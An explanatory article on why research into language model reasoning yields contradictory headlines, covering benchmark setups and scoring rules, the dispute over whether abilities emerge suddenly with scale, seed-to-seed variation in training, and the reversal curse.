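# Why research on language model reasoning keeps producing contradictory headline findings

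## What is disputed and how such claims are tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Since 2022 researchers have asked what else such programs can do, and their answers to several basic questions contradict one another. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) described in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* a model that solved more planning tasks than the best specialised programs. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* both that models "completely fail" to combine two facts without writing anything down and that they are "undeniably capable"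 of doing so. Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

In most of these disputes, the researchers counted correctly but used different setups. A *setup* consists of the model, its training, the questions, the prompt, the answer format, the scoring rule and the comparison.

### How a model learns and answers

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook account of how models are trained in stages. Developers begin with a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, are random. In *pretraining* they feed it a vast body of general text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the parameters so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. In symbols, they maximise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the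 number of earlier tokens the network uses. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months. *Fine-tuning* is shorter, later training on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, and typically takes minutes to hours. A model can learn a fact in either stage.

A user queries the finished model with a prompt. The network runs once to produce each token, and each run is called a *forward pass*. The software appends the new token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A starting value called the *seed* determines the draws, so two runs with different seeds can give different answers to the same question. Training runs also have seeds.

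Many models write out intermediate steps, called *chain-of-thought* (CoT), before answering, either because the prompt asks for them or because developers trained the model to do so. Each written step becomes input for the model's later passes. *Latent reasoning*, which some papers call implicit reasoning, means combining steps inside the network without writing them down. A common test for it is the *two-hop question*, which requires combining two facts. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires linking the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question does not name, is the *bridge entity*.

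A correct answer here proves little, because the training text may well have mentioned the song and Yoko Ono together. A *shortcut* is a way of reaching the right answer without using the ability being tested. To rule out shortcuts, researchers train models on *synthetic facts*, which are invented and so cannot have appeared in earlier training text. In one such set, a fictional Russ has a wife, Hay, who was born in the fictional city of Showing.

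### The parts of a setup

A benchmark looks like a fixed list of questions with a score at the end. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, treat it instead as five nested stages, so that the score of a model m is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, and P is the wording of the prompt. I covers how the model generates its answer, including how many tokens it may write and what makes it stop. E extracts an answer from the output and scores it, and A averages the scores into one number. Changing any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same.

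The way a benchmark is run can greatly change a model's score. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found one that cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it had answered anything. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, recovered 85.9 percentage points. Most changes matter far less. Switching the rule for extracting answers affected eight of the ten models in the audit, with a median shift of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one model scored between 74% and 80% on a 198-question science test across different prompts and degrees of randomness, and repeat runs of a single version varied just as much.

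An invented example shows how two ordinary choices, the prompt and the scoring rule, can combine. A tester gives one model 100 two-hop questions about birthplaces. The first prompt asks for an immediate answer, and the scoring rule is *exact match*, which gives an answer 1 if all of it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model names the right city 20 times but scores only 2%, because 18 of those answers are full sentences, such as "She was born in Lyon", where the key has only "Lyon". The tester then lets the model write its steps first and accepts the right city anywhere in the closing sentence. The model now names the right city 80 times and scores 80%.

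| | Exact match on the whole output | Right city accepted in the closing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 2% | 20% |
| Steps first, then answer | 0% | 80% |

If the tester had changed only the prompt, the score would have fallen to zero, because an output that includes written steps cannot match a one-word answer key. The natural conclusion, that writing out steps hurts performance, would have been wrong.

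Real cases come close to this. One way to score *Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a broad multiple-choice exam, is to read the probability the model gives to each answer letter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B scored 75.80% by this method with a conventional prompt, but near chance with a prompt format that did not suit the method. In another of the paper's experiments, one fixed set of outputs scored from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three rules extracted the answers.

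The setup also includes the *baseline*, the result against which researchers measure a gain. A baseline is only useful if it comes from the same procedure as the result being compared with it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, practitioners most often fool themselves by measuring their own model carefully and then comparing it with a leaderboard number that someone else measured differently.

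### Misleading passes and misleading fails

Eighteen of the invented model's failed answers under the first setup contained the right city. A failure that, like these, does not show that a model lacks an ability is called a *spurious failure*. A *spurious success* is a pass that can be explained by a shortcut, and so does not show that the model has the ability. Balesni and colleagues warn against both, and attribute spurious failures to artificial experiments that differ too much from how developers train leading models.

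Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. They argue that researchers on language models look almost exclusively for cases like the first, in which good performance is mistaken for competence.

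A model may have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test also demands something unrelated. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar, in which one version of the test asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other version compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results, presumably because it did not also require models to judge grammar when asked. Limits on computation can also hide an ability, since a model may fail a problem with a small allowance of reasoning tokens but solve it with a larger one.

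### "Can", "reliably does" and "cannot"

Showing that a model *can* do something takes one success that can't be explained by a shortcut or by luck. Random guessing on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, so on such a test the model has to score clearly above chance. Once luck and shortcuts are ruled out, the success rate doesn't matter to this claim.

The claim that a model *reliably does* something requires a high success rate over a stated set of questions. Stating the set matters as much as the rate, since 95% on short problems is weak evidence about performance on long ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under small variations. Such instability undermines the claim that a model reliably does something, but not the claim that it can.

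The claim that a model *cannot* do something is the hardest to support, because it requires failure under every reasonable elicitation. *Elicitation* is the prompting, examples, tools and token budget that testers use to draw out an ability, and it can matter a good deal. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 57.5% to 77.5% on the same 40 solvable planning tasks, though a set that small can reveal only large effects. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. Among the articles on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off.

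Testers can never try everything, so an experimental finding that a model cannot do something is always provisional. A mathematical proof can settle the question, but only for the conditions it assumes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass. The same work shows that models can compute more when they write out intermediate steps, so the proven limit applies only to a single pass.

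People also disagree about how much help a model can reasonably be given in a test. A hint that contains the solution is plainly too much, but chain-of-thought is contested. Kambhampati and colleagues object that asking for steps, or training on them, is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt". They are right if the goal is to learn what the model can do in a single pass, but someone deciding whether to use it for a job will want it tested with the steps.

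The invented model scored 20% when it answered at once and the tester accepted full sentences. One team, having ruled out shortcuts, could write "Language models can chain facts without writing them down". Another could write "Language models fail at simple two-step questions", since four in five answers were wrong. Both headlines fit the data, but one is about whether models can do this at all and the other about how often they do. The second does not mean that models cannot do it, though a reader may take it that way.

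Even the 20% has two possible meanings. The model may always solve the same 20 questions and never the other 80, or it may have a one-in-five chance on each. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the model repeatedly with different seeds. They often report the results as *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@10 stays at 20% in the first case but rises to about 89% in the second, because the chance of missing a question ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or roughly 11%. A headline writer could then report either 20% or 89% for the same model on the same questions.

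In the planning dispute, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans, on average, ran without errors and reached the goal. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about restacking blocks, GPT-4 solved roughly a third of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59%. If those successes were genuine, they would contradict the word "can't" in the paper's title, so the case for the title depends on showing that they were spurious. When the testers disguised the names of actions and objects, which leaves the logic of a puzzle intact, GPT-4 solved 1 problem in 600 without a worked example and 26 with one. The drop suggested that the model was retrieving familiar plans and adapting them.

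That inference was fair for the models of 2024, but it does not carry over to later ones. On new and much harder tasks, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 with the original names and 231 with the names disguised. The best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight types of puzzle through the disguise, but it lost very few tasks on the other four. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, even with the original names. Bowman (2021) warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers cite the failures of old or weak systems as if they were limits of current ones.

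### Planning, reasoning and generalizing

Some contradictions remain even when the setups match, because papers use the same words to mean different things. Each of the three disputed abilities can be defined by what a model produces or by the mechanism inside it.

Corrêa and colleagues define planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, however the model arrives at it. A checking program decides whether the sequence works. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as having an internal representation that causes a particular later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. In the models that plan in this sense, they found internal features that represent a coming word such as "accountant" and make the model write "an" rather than "a" before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*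 (2025) explains the contrast with a rhyme. Asked for a second line after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could write the same line by improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by settling on "rabbit" early and building the line towards it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning implicit when it occurs in the network's hidden activations and explicit when it appears in the output. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models, some with as few as a billion parameters. A model could plan implicitly and still be very bad at stacking blocks. In the same study, Hanna and Ameisen found that even their larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

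In the behavioural sense, reasoning is drawing correct conclusions from available knowledge. Song and colleagues note that researchers usually assess it through outputs because the networks are still largely opaque. In the mechanistic sense, a model reasons its way to Yoko Ono only if it represents Lennon internally and uses that representation to reach the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two ways to test this. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the bridge entity (here, Lennon) from the network's activations, but a network may hold information that it never uses. Altering the representation and checking whether the answer changes gives stronger evidence. In a well-known case, researchers trained a small network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board position inside the network, and when they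 edited it, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

A model generalizes when it succeeds on *out-of-distribution* questions, which differ from its training examples in the respect that matters. Questions that resemble the examples in that respect are *in-distribution*. Researchers need to specify the respect, since a problem may be familiar in topic but new in length. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) varied task, length and format separately in models trained from scratch, with full control of the training data, and found that written reasoning broke down outside the training distribution. This is direct evidence about those models, but whether it extends to commercial models, which have far broader training, is a separate question.

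In the mechanistic sense, a network generalizes if it has learned a general procedure rather than a store of cases. As Millière and Rathkopf put it, a table of memorised sums, however large, is not competence at addition. A network can also have learned a general procedure and still score poorly on tests. In work they cite on networks learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), a general procedure had formed while memorised answers were still interfering with it, and test scores stayed low until the memorised part faded. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that a well-established mechanism can justify crediting a system with untested applications, provided they fall within the domain and conditions the mechanism covers.

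## Scoring rules and the dispute over sudden abilities

In the work on modular addition, test scores stayed low through much of training and then rose. Since 2022 researchers have reported a similar-looking jump across finished models of different sizes, where small models fail a task almost completely and larger ones pass it. If these jumps are real, tests on today's models give little warning of what abilities, useful or dangerous, larger models will have. Critics argue that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. In 2026 van Duijn and colleagues still describe the suddenness as disputed.

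### The curves of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where they call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it but it is "not present in smaller models". They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then climbs well above that level.

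"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which in most model families of the time grew roughly in step with the number of parameters. It took eight cases from earlier work, all with *few-shot* prompts, which put a few solved examples before the question. Four came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. The table gives some of the thresholds.

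| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores rise above chance | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 70 to 280 billion | 3 to 5 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
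| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show why the idea attracted attention. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the problem and proposed a different design. PaLM later beat chance without those major changes, using several times as much training computation, so GPT-3's failure did not mean that models of this kind cannot do the task.

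Wei and colleagues allowed that an ability could appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The full list of emergent abilities had 137 entries, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still refers readers to it.

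They also anticipated the main objection. They wrote that scoring long answers by exact match could disguise steady small gains as emergence, since a model gets no credit for an answer that is nearly right. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice and other classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But on six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers at sizes where their scores had not yet improved.

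### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a complete alternative explanation on this objection. They start from the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. In many model families the average loss falls smoothly as the models get larger, roughly as a power law:

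loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If α is −0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has half the loss. Turning the loss back into a probability gives

p = e^(−loss)

so p climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Nothing has jumped so far.

Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long, like a number with L digits, and that the scoring rule is exact match. The model scores only if it gets every token right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is

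exact match ≈ p^L

A gentler rule is *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer. Leaving additions and deletions aside, the model gets each of the L tokens wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give these results:

| Chance that one token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Token edit distance (5(1 − p)) |
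|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

Exact match gains only three percentage points when p doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but about 45 when p rises by a much smaller amount, from 0.8 to 0.95. Edit distance falls linearly, by five times any increase in p.

A small test makes the bend look sharper. On 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call the resolution of the test. A model with p = 0.25 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring 0% on the test. The tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The four models would probably score about 0%, 3%, 33% and 77%, and a reader of the graph could easily think that the ability appeared between the second and third models.

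That zero would be a spurious failure. If each token is one digit, random guessing gets a five-digit answer right once in 100,000 tries, so the weakest model is right about a hundred times as often. It *can* do the task in the sense defined earlier, though not reliably.

The formula p^L is smooth, so exact match alone produces a steep curve, not a break. Schaeffer and colleagues name three factors that contribute to an apparent jump: a scoring rule that bends the curve, too few questions to measure the small models, and too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve. They concede that errors on different tokens are not really independent, as the formula assumes they are. If a model usually got all five digits right or all five wrong, exact match would follow p and the bend would disappear.

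Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because p^L is just p when the answer is a single letter. The scoring rule for these questions gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model that raises the right option from 20% to 30% still scores 0 if a wrong option has 35%. The score on a single question therefore jumps when the right option becomes the most probable, but the average over a whole test jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model size. This makes the argument weaker for the tasks that Wei and colleagues had put forward as counterexamples.

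### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the explanation on real outputs. They had GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, and scored the same outputs under both rules. As model size increased, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply under exact match, but improved steadily under token edit distance. When they generated more test questions, every model beat chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts.

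This is their best evidence, because only the scoring changed. But it covers just one model family, in the four sizes the public could query, and two tasks with long numerical answers, where the formula should work best.

For other families they had to rely on published results. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench an emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

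The emergence score is positive if the highest result belongs to a larger model than the lowest, and it is large when most steps between model sizes are small and one or two account for nearly the whole rise. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list that Wei labelled by hand, the emergent cases fell under four metrics, and two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

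The concentration of emergent tasks under those two scoring rules is striking, but how strong this evidence is depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use them. If most tasks do, most emergent tasks will too, whatever causes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that chance alone might produce some sharp curves. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or some 88,000 combinations to search.

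Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs are public. They took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the *Brier score*, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up, over the options, the squared gap between the probability the model gives an option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

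Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what that means. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each letter a quarter has 0.75. Neither model uses the question. A model can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the task, and only scores below 0.75 count as progress. Du and colleagues infer from the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better on the four tasks shown than it would have by giving every option equal probability.

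The same objection applies to measuring only the probability a model gives to the right option. As a model gets better at English, right and wrong options can both become more probable, but its answer depends on the gap between them. Exact match can miss early progress on a task, while a continuous metric can rise before any progress on the task has begun.

In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image networks, for which they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified several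 in a row correctly.

These experiments prove that a choice of metric can create a jump, but they cannot prove that it created any particular jump Wei and colleagues reported. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it did. They write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that the ones already claimed are likely a mirage. The word "mirage" in their title suggests a stronger claim, even with the question mark.

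### Useful answers and loss thresholds

Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is arbitrary and tells the user little.

Exact match is worth reporting because it is a fair test of whether a model does something reliably. It is a poor test of whether a smaller model lacks the ability entirely, which is the question Schaeffer and colleagues raised. A model that gets one five-digit sum in a thousand right is useless as a calculator, so for its users the ability does arrive later. But that success rate is a hundred times the rate of chance, which contradicts the 2022 definition's claim that the ability is "not present" in smaller models.

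Wei's point about prediction is harder to answer. He says a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it on small models to forecast when exact-match scores will rise sharply in large ones, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In principle, researchers could use the formula to make such a forecast by extrapolating the loss, converting it to p and raising p to the power L. But Schaeffer and colleagues checked the formula on models that already existed, and fitting a known curve is easier than forecasting an unknown one. Wei notes that researchers could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models with about a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict some abilities even from models with half the compute.

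He also gives cases that the metric does not explain. On a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. He responds to the complaint that the graphs use a logarithmic scale by pointing out that the GPT-3 arithmetic curve still spikes on a linear one. He also argues that even if someone trained models of every intermediate size and found a continuous curve, its flat part could not be used to predict when the rise begins.

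To look for such flat stretches, Du and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. For the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they saved and tested a copy about every 43 billion tokens of training. They plotted each result against the model's pretraining loss at that point instead of its size.

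Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained long enough to match a bigger model's loss also matched its scores. On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 11% for the right next token. The four sets were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a collection of school mathematics problems. On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the right choice and with the Brier score, and found the same threshold.

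They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. The older definition in terms of size then follows. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on size roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of growth removes, and N₀ and β are positive constants. If an ability needs a loss below some threshold η, it needs a model with at least N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/β) parameters.

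This is stronger evidence than anything in the 2022 curves, because Du and colleagues held so much of the setup fixed and the threshold remained when they changed the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues had described emergence as both sharp and unpredictable, and this result supports only the second. Past the threshold, the models' scores climb gradually rather than jump. The point where the climb begins is still hard to predict, because the long flat stretch before it doesn't show where it will end. The loss threshold of 2.2 is also specific to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer, so it isn't directly comparable with loss values from models trained on other text.

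### One run for each size

Almost every curve in this dispute comes from one training run for each model size. Training a large model is expensive, and researchers assumed that a second run with another seed would give much the same result.

Suppose that a model either learns a task and scores 90%, or fails to learn it and scores 0%. Across five model sizes, the chance that a model learns the task rises evenly from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many training runs therefore rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But a laboratory that trains only one model of each size can't measure that average. It has a 57% chance of finding a single clean jump, with scores of 0% up to some size and 90% at every larger size. Most of the other outcomes zigzag. Two laboratories that each find a clean jump may well find it at different sizes.

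Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found real cases like this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. In a similar counting task, some seeds gave a nearly straight line across sizes and others a sudden jump, even though the training data and settings were the same.

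As the addition models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size. The average rose more smoothly, and so did the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy. But models with one layer (one stage of processing in the network) never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. So there was a real minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated that minimum.

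They also checked whether exact match had created the two clusters. Exact match fails an answer for a single wrong token, so they replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which varies continuously. The clusters remained. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for this, because if it were right, a continuous metric should have merged the two groups into one smooth spread.

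Repeating the experiment on large models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the upper layers with random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. The table shows how the results were distributed across runs.

| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | Results over 80 runs |
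|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | Two clusters, near 0% and at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | over 20% | All runs around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so models that scored near 0% were failing to produce a valid answer letter. The runs differed mainly in whether the model learned to answer in the required form, an incidental demand of the test like those Millière and Rathkopf describe. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU might partly reflect the same problem. But format can't fully explain that threshold, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt. Du and colleagues think the difference is that MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies a passage containing the needed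 information and MMLU does not.

In a third experiment, the two clusters came from the rule each model had learned, not from format. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. With a training mixture that mostly favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each applied one rule throughout. Their average score would describe hardly any of them. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly.

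These are all small models, or larger ones with a part reset. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether its abilities vary the same way. Still, the experiments show that a jump between two single runs is weak evidence that an ability appears at a threshold size, even when the metric is continuous.

### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined training runs of Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, on simple tasks. In one task, the prompt gives a string of characters and then repeats all but the last character, which the model has to supply. In another, the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving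 something.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the right token, which is the p in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. In these runs p stayed very small for a long time and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, whereas on the mirage account p should rise smoothly and only the score should jump. For most of training the copies are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run.

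The jumps came at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

To find the cause, the researchers examined *attention heads*, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. After it, one attended to the previous token and another to the place the model had to copy from. The researchers then took the version of the model saved just before the jump and gave some of its heads the attention patterns from just after it. Changing 16 heads gave the earlier version most of the later one's performance. Changing fewer helped less, so the skill depended on several heads working together.

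This is causal evidence that learning where to attend was holding these models back. It looks somewhat stronger than it is because the researchers picked the 16 heads that most affected the answer they were measuring. In separate experiments on artificial puzzles, where they knew the correct pattern in advance, they nudged every head's attention towards it. Models that had made no progress in 10,000 steps then learned almost at once.

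Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Each measurement also tracks a single prompt. The jump comes at somewhat different times for different prompts on the same task, so a test that averages over many prompts could show a more gradual rise.

The problem with metrics also affects some reports of a jump during training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They found a point at which its output changed from fragments to words, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual there. But one of their measures was the number of correct words, and a word is correct only if every letter is, so the formula p^L could explain much of the change.

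An ability can appear suddenly while a single model trains, or suddenly with size when finished models are compared, and neither implies the other. Suppose that every run learns a skill in one abrupt step, at a random moment that tends to come earlier in larger models. The share of runs that have the skill by the end of training can then grow gradually with size, even though each run learned it abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues offer this explanation for the rising success rates that Zhao and colleagues found. Conversely, a skill might build up slowly during training in every model above some minimum size and never appear in smaller models, which would make it sudden with size but gradual during training. Du and colleagues' threshold fits neither description exactly, because it is a level of loss, and loss falls both as models grow and as training goes on.

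A proper statement about emergence therefore has to specify what is changing, as well as the questions and the scoring rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph by a different Zhao, makes this part of its definition of emergence. It also gives a simple model of how skills can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose that a network learns many separate skills, each all at once, and that skill i matters for a fraction fᵢ of the text. The loss is then roughly the sum of fᵢ over the skills the network has not yet learned. Each new skill lowers the loss slightly, and if the network learns common skills first and rare ones later, thousands of these small steps add up to a smooth curve. The smooth overall loss that Schaeffer and colleagues took as their starting point is therefore compatible with abrupt learning of any particular skill.

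## The reversal curse and how a fact was learned

A model with a low loss on a sentence predicts its words well in the order they appear, but may not be able to use the fact in another order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences of the form "A is B", then gave them B and asked for A. The models failed almost completely, although they could reverse the same kind of fact when it appeared in the prompt. Researchers still disagree about whether such models lack the reversed fact or store it but cannot retrieve it.

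### Facts about invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on three groups of 30 facts. The first group always gave the name before the description, and the second always gave the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The test questions used new wordings, and only exact matches counted as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

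| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a model can match a name exactly more easily than a long description.

Exact match can hide partial learning, as the dispute over sudden abilities showed, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. For the facts with the name first, they gave each model the description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four model sizes with three seeds each, and neither of two statistical tests found a difference in any run. Thirty facts are too few to rule out a very small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the right name was, on average, slightly less probable than the random one.

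To find a setup that avoided the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size, used models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, replaced GPT-3 with Llama-1, and enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. In another experiment, they taught Llama-1 models instructions instead of descriptions. Models trained on "Answer <question> with <answer>" later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, while those trained on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>" stayed below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

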